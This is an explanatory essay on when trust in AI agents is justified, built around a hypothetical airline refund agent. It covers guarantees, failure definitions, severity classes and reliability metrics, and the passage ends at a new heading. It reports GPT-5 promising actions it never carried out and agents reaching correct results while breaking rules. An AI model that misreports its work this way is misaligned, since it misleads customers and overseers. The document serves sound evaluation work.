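# Guarantees of performance, safety and behaviour in failure as grounds for trusting AI agents

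## What makes trust in an AI agent justified

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions with tools over many steps. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. On its own, it can only return text. The software, called the scaffold, gives it instructions, a memory and tools such as a browser, a customer database or a payment service. The scaffold also runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends.

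An agent that gets a refund rule wrong pays out the money, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake misinforms one person, who may notice. Anyone who hands work to an agent therefore wants some guarantee first. A guarantee is a claim about an agent's behaviour, together with its operating conditions and the support that entitles someone to rely on it. The operating conditions are the tasks, users, tools, inputs and permissions the claim covers. A seller's claim that an agent is 97 per cent accurate guarantees very little unless the seller also states which requests and tools it applies to and how the accuracy was measured.

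In a hypothetical case, an airline receives 10,000 refund requests a month and is considering an AI agent to handle them. The agent would read each message, look up the booking, apply the fare rules, and then pay, refuse or pass the case to a member of staff. The airline would buy the agent from a software company that built it on an AI laboratory's model. A manager at the airline has to decide whether to switch it on.

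### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do what you need. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from the philosopher Goldberg and gives seat belts and heating systems as everyday examples of things we rely on. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what more it requires. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever deserves that trust.

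People's use of an AI system can also differ from the trust they report in it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people say they trust a system but don't use it, and others in which people call a system untrustworthy but follow its advice. If the airline's staff say they like the refund agent, the manager still doesn't know whether they will rely on it or whether it deserves their trust.

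Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of an agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. By that definition, a polished interface is as much an assurance as a test report, and the manager needs some way of telling them apart.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in a model as perceiving that it can keep some contract and accepting vulnerability to its actions. A contract is any expectation about the model's behaviour, and Jacovi and colleagues insist that people make it explicit. There is no trust if the person perceives no risk. Trust is *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If their trust doesn't change,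 something else was producing it. For example, a rich company may well produce both a good model and a handsome interface, so a buyer who judges by the interface will often choose well, but the buyer's trust is still unwarranted because the model's trustworthiness didn't cause it.

In an older line of work, engineering psychologists have studied whether people trust machines the right amount. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See described trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. They argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, where people rely on a machine as much as its capabilities justify. Trusting a machine more than it deserves leads to misuse, and trusting it too little leads to disuse.

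*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. A manager who trusts an agent because of a slick demonstration, and happens to have picked a good one, has the right amount of trust for a bad reason and will probably use the same reason to choose the next agent.

### Evidence of competence and of alignment

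Both standards compare trust with trustworthiness, which the manager can't observe directly. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) instead consider trust justified when it is well founded on the evidence available to the person who trusts. They mean the standard to be undemanding, so the evidence only has to make trust permissible, not obligatory. The manager's trust can therefore be justified even if the agent is untrustworthy, for example if the software company forged a test report so well that no reasonable buyer would have caught it.

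The evidence has to bear on two things. Competence is having the capabilities to do what one is supposed to do. Alignment is fit with the user's values and interests. And trust has two targets, the assistant and its developers, which makes four conditions in all:

- the assistant has the capabilities its job requires;
- the assistant is aligned with its users' values and interests;
- the developers are competent to build an assistant with those capabilities;
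- the developers have the competence, motives and commitments to build one that is aligned.

Deciding whether to trust an assistant requires examining its developers as well as testing it. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who takes a travel assistant for a trusted friend, although it is designed to favour flights and hotels from companies that have paid for access. The assistant is working as designed and would pass a test of booking accuracy. The airline could face a similar problem if the software company charges for every request the agent closes, because the company would then earn more when the agent closes doubtful cases than when it passes them to staff.

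Manzini and colleagues wrote with individual users in mind, and they concede that a simple division into assistants and developers oversimplifies a long supply chain. That chain matters a good deal to an organisation. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) contrasts a programmer, who may inspect and reject what an agent produces, with an organisation that relies on the agent's behaviour and so faces questions of governance, accountability and long-term impact. The refund manager is in the organisation's position. No one at the airline will read 10,000 decisions a month, and the passengers, whose interests differ from the airline's, did not choose the agent.

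On this account, trust is a way of coping with uncertainty, so the more evidence a person has, the less they need to trust. A patient who knows nothing about a surgeon's motives can still rely on the hospital because of professional norms, certification and law. The philosophical literature calls this confidence, or "assured reliance". One line of argument in that literature holds that parties who may have competing interests should deal on the basis of assurances and guarantees, which reduce the need for trust. An airline and its supplier are a good example of such parties.

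The manager's job is to reduce how much the airline has to take on trust. Manzini and colleagues look for evidence in the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and oversight of both by outside bodies. They expect some uncertainty to remain because agents act so autonomously, so documentation can indicate that an agent is trustworthy but can't fully prove it.

### The objection that only persons can deserve trust

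Some philosophers think the whole discussion rests on a confusion. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti and colleagues set out the argument behind such remarks. On this argument, an entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or honours moral obligations to them. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. They cannot be untrustworthy either, because the concept does not apply to them.

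Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the first premise. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they argue that artefacts acquire obligations from their functions, much as a heart malfunctions when it stops pumping blood properly. They arrive at this view after finding a problem with the rival view that an AI system's commitments come from its design plan. Suppose a cancer-detection system is designed to crash whenever it meets an ordinary tumour. It keeps every commitment by following its plan, yet no one would call it as trustworthy as a system without that feature. Judged by the system's function, the design itself is faulty. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) questions whether a tool can have the kind of commitments and obligations that would ground trustworthiness.

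Zanotti and colleagues instead keep goodwill in the human notion of trust and define a second notion for AI. Both notions require reliability and something beyond it, and in both the person who trusts is vulnerable. For AI, the additional requirements are ethical, such as fairness and respect for human autonomy. Some skin-cancer detectors, for example, perform very well in testing but markedly worse on dark skin, which is a problem of fairness as well as reliability.

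Manzini and colleagues give two further replies. First, people can trust an AI system derivatively, by trusting those who built or checked it. Second, mere reliance, in the strict sense, presupposes a regularity that opaque and fairly autonomous systems often lack. The uncertainty typical of trust is therefore present even if the goodwill is missing. Everett and colleagues add that participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows how people think, but, as Everett and colleagues note, it doesn't settle whether they are right.

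The objection does get something practical right. If an agent has no goodwill, its warm tone is no reason to rely on it, and its promise to be careful is a reason only to the extent that testing shows such promises go with careful behaviour. Someone other than the agent must also answer for any harm it causes. Beyond that, the dispute doesn't change the manager's work. "Alignment" can be a claim about behaviour, that the agent keeps serving the right interests in cases nobody tested, and that claim needs evidence whether or not the agent has motives.

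### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

Evidence about behaviour has its own difficulty, because no one can trace how a large model arrives at its output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. No human could know every such element of most computer simulations, and certainly not of a large AI model.

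Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that people can be justified in believing the results anyway. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from a bad one, the next cup is more likely to be good, and people can benefit from this without looking inside the machine.

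Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. Verification and validation check that the program correctly carries out its mathematical model and that its results match the world. Robustness analysis tests whether differently built models agree. The other two are a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. They rate verification and validation as strong support and expert knowledge alone as weak, since experts can be idiosyncratic. They also demand more than Goldman did, because whoever relies on one of these sources must have reasons to think the source reliable too. Those reasons need support in turn, and they admit that they can't say where the chain ends. With an AI agent, for example, the airline relies on a test, the test relies on a program that marks the answers, and somebody has to have checked the marking.

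A high score alone does not justify trust in an AI agent. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort some 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, so the network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that it still gave nobody a justification for believing that a person is a criminal from facial traits alone. A system's outputs can match the labels even when the labels or the whole idea of the task is unsound.

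Humphreys raised what may be the most awkward problem for this theory. A process can be right nearly always and still, very rarely, make an error so grave that people should stop calling it reliable. The standard example is a forensic system that places one innocent person at a crime scene. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) accepts that the challenge is serious. It argues that such errors occur when one of the indicators of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and proposes conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their assessment. This helps explain an error after it happens, but a buyer has to decide beforehand. Humphreys' objection seems right for that purpose, so one overall success rate isn't enough to decide on, and grave errors need a separate limit.

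Other critics accept the theory but find it incomplete. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, grant that a reliable process can justify a belief. But they argue that when the consequences for people are serious, morally justifying action on that belief also requires human procedures around the machine. They also limit claims of reliability to data similar to the model's training data. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that the process includes the person who reads the output. When a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while an operator who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same software can therefore be part of a reliable process with one user and an unreliable one with another. They also argue that the required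 level of reliability rises with the moral stakes, and that most users and affected people must rely on certification because they can't run tests themselves.

So opacity does not rule out relying on an agent. *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) similarly concludes from AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein structures, that scientists need not trust the system itself if someone has shown empirically that it is reliable in the context at hand and the evaluators are trustworthy. But an agent often acts before anyone forms a belief about its output, so a different belief needs justifying. The manager has to believe that the agent will handle next month's requests acceptably, even though conditions may have changed by then.

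### Five kinds of support for a guarantee

Support for that belief can take five forms, and a seller who says "guaranteed" may mean any of them.

The most common guarantee is a measured success rate. The software company runs the agent on 1,000 of the airline's past requests, and the agent handles 970 correctly. Jacovi and colleagues list what such a result assumes. The test data must represent real use and be labelled correctly, conditions must not have changed much since, and the measure must capture the contract, so that only an agent able to keep it can pass. Any of these assumptions can fail. The airline may have drawn the requests from a quiet month, changed its fare rules since then, or checked the size of each refund but not who received it.

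A statistical upper limit on an error rate allows for the possibility that good test results were partly luck. Even if none of the 1,000 test refunds went to the wrong person, the true rate of that error may be above zero. If the tests were independent and representative, a standard calculation puts the 95 per cent upper confidence limit at about 0.3 per cent. Over repeated testing, a limit computed this way falls below the true rate no more than 5 per cent of the time. At 10,000 requests a month, an error rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30 misdirected refunds. The limit depends on every assumption behind the measured rate, and also on the tests being independent. They are not independent if the 1,000 requests are near-copies of ten, in which case they provide little more information than those ten would.

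A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody tried. No one can currently prove that a language model will always read a complaint correctly, if only because no one can define a correct reading mathematically. It is much easier to prove that the payment code never issues a single payment larger than the fare. Such a proof starts from a description of the system and a chosen property, and it fails as a guarantee when the running system differs from the description or the property leaves out the harm that matters.

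Alternatively, the airline can restrict what the agent is able to do. Runtime enforcement consists of checks outside the model that allow, block or change its actions before they take effect. For example, the checks might allow refunds only to the card that paid for the booking and send anything above €500 to staff. These rules hold however strangely the model behaves, but only if every payment passes through the check and the check has the necessary facts. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) shows that a guard is sound relative to a set of possible worlds that someone has supplied. The guard may accept an observation only when every world in the set that matches it passes the checks, so it gives no protection against a possibility missing from the set. The paper also describes an agent that keeps a successful check in its context after an edit has invalidated the evidence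 for it. Similarly, if a passenger changes a booking between the eligibility check and the payment, the agent pays based on a fact that is no longer true.

The last kind of support is a promise by someone, such as a supplier under a warranty or an insurer, to pay if things go wrong. Relying on it requires no understanding of the agent. Its value depends on its wording and on the promisor's ability to pay, so an exclusion or a bankruptcy can make it worthless. Even full payment does not change how the agent behaves, and money cannot make up for some losses, such as a stranded passenger missing a funeral.

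A serious guarantee will usually combine several of these. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it is one way to set out how they fit together.

### Performance, safety and behaviour in failure

Whatever the grounds for trusting an agent, a manager has to ask what they show about how well it will do the task, what harm it can cause, and what it does when conditions deteriorate or it fails.

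Describing behaviour in failure requires distinguishing a fault from a failure. A fault is a cause, such as a broken tool; a failure is behaviour that departs from what was required. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows the difference. Its guidance software included modules from Ariane 4, and one of them converted a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The fault was that Ariane 5's value was too large to fit. The failure came about 37 seconds after launch, when the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. Durán notes that the system had worked properly on every Ariane 4 flight, so its record was excellent until the conditions changed. A fault can also lead to degradation, which is reduced but usable performance, rather than breakdown, which is loss of the intended function.

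Suppose the refund agent's 30 errors in 1,000 were all small, either refunds a few euros too low or refusals that staff would have overturned. Its performance is good, but that is little evidence of safety, because nobody making those requests was trying to trick it into paying a stranger. The airline therefore adds the rule that refunds go only to the original card, which blocks that theft. Performance drops slightly because passengers whose cards have expired now have to wait for staff.

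Then one evening the payment service slows down. It accepts a refund, but the confirmation never reaches the agent, so the agent assumes the payment failed and sends the money again. Each payment goes to the right card, is below €500 and doesn't exceed the fare. The slow payment service is the fault and the second payment is the failure, which neither the accuracy test nor the card rule covered. If the agent had stopped paying, told passengers to expect a delay and put their cases in a queue for staff, the agent's service would have degraded. If the agent had stopped answering altogether, it would have broken down.

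An agent can also be safe and handle failures well without performing well. An agent that passed every request to staff would misdirect no money and handle a payment outage without trouble, but the airline would have no reason to buy it because it would resolve no requests itself.

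## State what the agent must do and how often it may fail

The refund agent's score of 970 out of 1,000 doesn't commit the software company to anything. If the agent pays someone twice next month, the company can reply that it never promised 100 per cent. A claim is testable only if some result would show it to be false. The manager has to specify that result before anyone runs a test, because afterwards people may be tempted to exclude an inconvenient case.

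Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The envelope is their name for the operating conditions, and it includes the drift and hostile behaviour that the system must cope with. For the refund agent, the claim might read:

> Release 3 of the refund agent uses the model, instructions, tools and payment checks listed in the annex. It handles up to 10,000 refund requests a month that passengers write in English about the airline's own tickets, including fraudulent requests and those made while the payment service is slow. For six months after it goes live, minor failures occur in at most 5 per cent of requests, serious failures in at most 1 in 500 and severe failures in at most 1 in 100,000. The annex defines each class of failure.

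The release number matters because the software company can rewrite the instructions, or the AI laboratory can update the model, without changing the product's name. Pan and colleagues want measured results for the exact configuration deployed. Anyone who changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow should record the change and retest whatever it affects.

The conditions determine how useful the claim is. If the company excluded periods when the payment service is slow, the claim would be easier to support, but the agent could then pay passengers twice without breaching it. An exclusion is acceptable if the airline can recognise the excluded cases and send them to staff. Software can detect Portuguese fairly well, but excluding "unusual requests" would let the company deny responsibility for almost any failure.

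A failure rate also needs a denominator. In Californian road-test records that Pan and colleagues analyse, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Pony AI's 43 times, yet Waymo's rate per mile was little more than a third of Pony AI's. The refund claim counts failures per request. There would be 60,000 requests in six months, too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000, so the number of tests needed has to be calculated separately.

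### What counts as a failure

An agent that makes payments obviously fails when it sends the wrong amount or pays the wrong person. Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable processes as failures, such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches, even when the result is correct.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), a study from the travel-technology company Amadeus, shows how much an agent's success rate can depend on what counts as success. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database. τ-bench mainly checks whether the agent reached the correct end state. The study counted a task as a success only if the agent had also followed the rules, stated them correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. On the airline tasks,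 this lowered GPT-5's success rate from 60 to 44 per cent and Mistral-Large-3's from 40 to 9 per cent.

GPT-5 judged the agents' work, including its own, but Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline cases of "corrupt success" by hand and confirmed about 94 per cent of them. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the percentages are dated, but the scoring problem remains for any agent that can reach the right result in the wrong way.

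GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action once the customer confirmed it, then never called the tool. A refund agent that did this would leave a passenger waiting for money that no one had sent. The definition of failure should therefore include false statements as well as wrong payments. Air Canada went before a tribunal after its chatbot gave a passenger inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

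To make such a definition checkable, someone has to turn it into rules. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then checks records of its work against them. Some of the rules govern what the agent may say and others the order of its steps. The tool also lists forbidden sequences of tool calls and the values that each call may contain. For the refund agent, examples would be:

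- tell a passenger that a refund is on its way only after the payment service has accepted it;
- check eligibility before paying;
- never follow an unconfirmed payment with a second one for the same ticket;
- pay only to the card that bought the ticket.

AgentPex extracts only rules that the instructions state explicitly. If refund staff all know never to cancel the return flight of a passenger who is already abroad, but nobody has written the rule down, the tool won't check for it. The manager should ask staff for such rules before writing the definition.

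Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. That is sensible, but an agent that handed every request to a person would then meet every failure limit. The claim therefore also needs to include a minimum share of requests that the agent resolves itself. The airline can set this minimum based on the staff time it hopes to save.

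They also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. This standard is harder to apply because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. The manager can get much of the benefit by checking the agent's actions instead. For example, it counts as a failure if the agent pays the right amount without looking up the fare rule.

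### Severity classes

Counting broken rules isn't enough, because some violations can do more harm than others. In one record that Sharma and colleagues examined, a customer with seven flight reservations asked an agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex found that the agent had broken a rule against subjective comments by remarking that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and that it had never checked whether the cancellations had gone through. The remark was harmless, but an unnoticed failed cancellation could cost the customer the price of a flight. Cao and colleagues concede that their all-or-nothing test treats every violation as equally disqualifying.

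A severity class groups failures with similar consequences, and each class has its own permitted failure rate. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts four classes from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard, and assigns a response to each. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing, and a critical one requires human review before anyone relies on the result. Marginal failures need only periodic sampling, and negligible ones need no immediate response.

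The thresholds don't transfer as easily as the labels. In the military standard, according to slides from the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, the catastrophic class begins at a death or a loss of $10 million. A refund agent is unlikely to do anything that bad, so every failure would land in the lower classes. The airline has to write its own, with costs in dollars, the currency of its accounts:

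| Class | Example | Cost of each | Permitted rate | Expected per month | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A refund slightly too low, or a refusal that staff reverse the same day | $5 | 5 per cent | 500 | $2,500 |
| Serious | A second payment for the same ticket, or a refusal that wrongly leaves a passenger without a refund | $200 | 1 in 500 | 20 | $4,000 |
| Severe | Cancelling the wrong booking and stranding a family abroad | $20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | $2,000 |
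| Total | | | | | $8,500 |

### Choosing the permitted rates

The easiest starting point is the error rate of the people who do the work now. The airline can have someone mark a sample of past staff decisions by the same definitions and classes. If staff pay twice in 1 case in 400, an agent that does so in 1 in 500 is an improvement, provided both faced the same mix of cases. But this comparison leaves out how errors cluster. Forty employees make different mistakes on different days, while an agent that misreads a new fare rule may do so in every request that involves it. The staff's error rate may also be too high to accept, even if the airline is used to it.

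Expected loss puts a price on the errors. For each class, the manager multiplies the number of requests by the failure rate and the cost of a failure, then adds the results:

expected monthly loss = 10,000 × (0.05 × $5 + 0.002 × $200 + 0.00001 × $20,000) = $8,500

The airline has budgeted $10,000 a month for errors, so the agent is $1,500 under budget. But this depends heavily on the cost of a severe failure, which the manager can hardly know because one may never have happened. Errors exceed the budget once a severe failure costs more than $35,000. If it costs $200,000 instead of $20,000, severe failures alone cost $20,000 a month and the total rises to $26,500. To get back within budget without improving the other classes, the agent would have to keep severe failures to about 1 in 570,000 requests.

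The airline may need to do more even if it meets its budget. British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a court decision of 1949, this has meant that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose that holding each payment for an hour would cost $300 a month and save $2,000 by preventing half of the serious failures. By this standard, the airline should do it even though $8,500 is within budget. The test deliberately favours safety, so a precaution may still be necessary if it costs somewhat more than it saves, though there is no agreed figure for how much more.

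Where failures can kill, industries often fix the targets in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, gives these upper limits, each of them an order of magnitude:

| Failure condition | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

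The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure from a target for the whole aircraft. If systems may cause at most one fatal accident in 10 million hours, and a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one, then each condition may occur at most once in a billion hours. The refund agent's limit of 1 in 100,000 can be divided the same way, because it covers all severe failures together. If a severe failure can happen in ten ways, each has a limit of about 1 in a million.

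The FAA treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement, and it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. For the airline, this would mean that one misreading by the model must never be enough to cancel a family's flights, so a separate check has to confirm the cancellation first. Functional safety, the engineering of automatic protection in machinery and industrial plants, works in a similar way. Its main standard, IEC 61508, defines four integrity levels, each permitting a tenth of the dangerous failures allowed at the level below.

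AI agents have no targets with that kind of history. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget" of severity-weighted failures per 1,000 requests, with a limit of 0.1 per cent for the strictest class of use. At the airline's volume, that limit allows ten failures a month. Ten double payments would be a good result, but ten stranded families would be a disaster, so the manager still needs a separate limit for each class of failure.

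### When nobody reviews the output

Trusting an agent requires stronger evidence when nobody reviews its work before it takes effect. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* gives the example of a software patch. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main concern is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch itself, the main concern becomes the impact of a failure, because nobody will notice a subtle error until the software fails in use.

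If staff reviewed every decision and caught nine in ten severe errors, the agent could make one severe error per 10,000 requests and passengers would still suffer only one per 100,000. Without review, the agent itself could make only one per 100,000. The manager should measure how many errors reviewers catch, since people who approve hundreds of correct decisions a day may stop reading them closely.

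Autonomy can also make each failure worse. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, notes that an agent that only gives advice mostly wastes time when it is wrong, while one that can act may make unsafe changes that are slow to reverse. The survey presents this as a design rule, not a measurement.

MIL-STD-882E builds the same idea into its procedure. Smith's (2012) conference talk on the standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, describes five categories of software by degree of control. The highest covers software that acts with no possibility of safe detection and intervention before harm occurs. The next category down covers software that leaves time for an independent mechanism to intervene. The category and the severity of the hazard determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. The standard concerns software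 that controls hardware, but the distinction also applies to payments. Software that sends refunds immediately belongs in the highest category. Holding each refund for an hour while a separate program checks for duplicates would move the software down one category.

### Where expected loss misleads

Expected loss lets good results in one class offset bad results in another. An agent that made no minor errors could have severe failures at more than twice the permitted rate and still cost the airline $8,500 a month. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also calculates safety from the probability and severity of violations, but keeps the result out of its overall reliability score so that a good average can't hide rare catastrophes. The airline should likewise treat the limit for each class as binding, whatever the total expected loss.

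An average also doesn't show how much losses vary from month to month. If minor and serious failures run at their expected level, about nine months in ten cost the airline $6,500 and most of the others cost $26,500. Over a year, the chance of at least one severe failure is about 70 per cent. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses spectral risk measures, which give the worst outcomes more weight than the common ones. The simplest such measure averages only the worst cases. For the refund agent, the worst tenth of months average $26,500, or $206,500 if a severe failure costs ten times as much. A large airline can absorb either loss, but a small travel agency might go bankrupt in its first bad month, before less costly months could offset the loss.

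Any figure the manager enters for a missed funeral will be arbitrary. When harm is irreversible like this, the manager would do better to follow the aviation rule that no single failure may cause it than to enter a larger number in the formula.

The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider ground crew and other people outside the aircraft where relevant. Passengers are in a similar position with the refund agent, since they bear the losses from many of its errors. If the agent wrongly refuses a $200 refund and the passenger gives up, the airline's accounts show a saving of $200. A manager who used only those accounts would rate the agent higher the more often it did this, so the calculation must count the passenger's $200 as a loss.

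## Measure how well and how consistently it performs

The refund agent handled 970 of 1,000 past requests correctly, but the software company ran each request only once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may get a request right on one run and wrong on the next. Developers can turn off this randomness on some models, but the output may still vary because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. A single run therefore can't show whether the agent always gets those 30 requests wrong, or whether they were chance failures among many requests that it usually gets right.

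### Success on every attempt

To measure how consistently an agent performs, someone has to run the same requests several times. Researchers summarise the results with two measures, pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. It suits work where someone can check the results and keep a good one, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which matters more when every attempt takes effect.

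Two agents can both succeed 90 per cent of the time on average but differ in consistency. An erratic agent might have a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, while a steady one always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. If attempts are independent, the erratic agent's pass^8, the chance that it succeeds at a task eight times in a row, is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. The steady agent's pass^8 is 90 per cent, because its result on each task is the same every time.

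*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this difference with a score called outcome consistency. If p is the agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The score for a task is therefore 0 if the agent solves it half the time and 1 if the agent always or never solves it.

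| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| pass@8 | over 99.99 per cent | 90 per cent |
| pass^8 | 43 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the consistency score means little without the average. The score also overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0.

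Pass^k is also easy to get wrong. It has to be calculated for each task and then averaged, because raising the overall 90 per cent to the eighth power would give 43 per cent for both agents, however consistent each one is. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60 per cent. Estimating pass^8 this way takes at least eight runs of each task. The refund agent's 97 per cent comes from a single run, so its pass^8 could be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent.

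Eight successes in a row matter even though most passengers ask for a refund only once, partly because a steady agent is easier to manage. If all its failures involve group bookings, the airline can send those bookings to staff, whereas an erratic agent's failures have no such pattern. Erratic behaviour also rewards people who try again. If an agent wrongly approves a tenth of fraudulent claims at random, someone who submits the same claim eight times has a 57 per cent chance of getting paid. But a steady agent's mistakes affect the same people every time, so a passenger it wrongly refuses gains nothing by asking again.

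### How reliable recent agents are

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a team at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures among them:

- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
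- robustness, or whether it keeps performing when conditions change;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often it breaks constraints and how serious the violations are.

The team tested the agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the simulated customer service benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. The team then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the names and data formats in the tools. They measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under each change by its ordinary accuracy, capping the result at 1. They also asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task, and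 used a language model to look for violations in the records.

Consistency was low across all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They were better at choosing the same kinds of action than at performing them in the same order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, which makes costs hard to budget. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The team thinks this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, so they vary more between runs. Part of the effect may come from the formula, though, since it gives a weak model that reliably fails the same consistency score as a strong one that reliably succeeds.

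In the robustness tests, most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Somewhat surprisingly, rewording the instructions hurt performance more, and the size of the drop varied a lot from model to model. The airline's thousands of passengers will ask for the same thing in different words, so a test built from uniformly worded requests would miss this problem.

Newer models' stated confidence matched their actual success rates more closely, but it was not consistently better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Newer models also broke fewer constraints, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation in every model was an incorrect charge or refund. The refund agent's whole job is paying refunds, so the lower overall rate should do little to reassure the manager.

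Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy kept rising but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The team's online dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, adds that the gap between pass@k and pass^k is substantial for every model, and that the same agent can score quite differently on the two benchmarks. A supplier's good score on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of how well its agent will do another.

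Measuring consistency separately would be redundant for an agent that always succeeded. Even an erratic agent with a 99 per cent chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 92 per cent, which is close to that of a steady agent. But the airline is buying an agent with a measured success rate of 97 per cent, and at that level the gap between erratic and steady agents is still wide.

The team acknowledges that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that it used only one scaffold for each. Its safety results depend on a language model's judgement, and its choice of measures is partly subjective. Setting randomness to zero may have made agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. A buyer today would probably choose a newer model than any of the 15. The airline should use the method rather than the scores, by repeating requests, rewording them, and looking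 at the results separately.

### Time horizons

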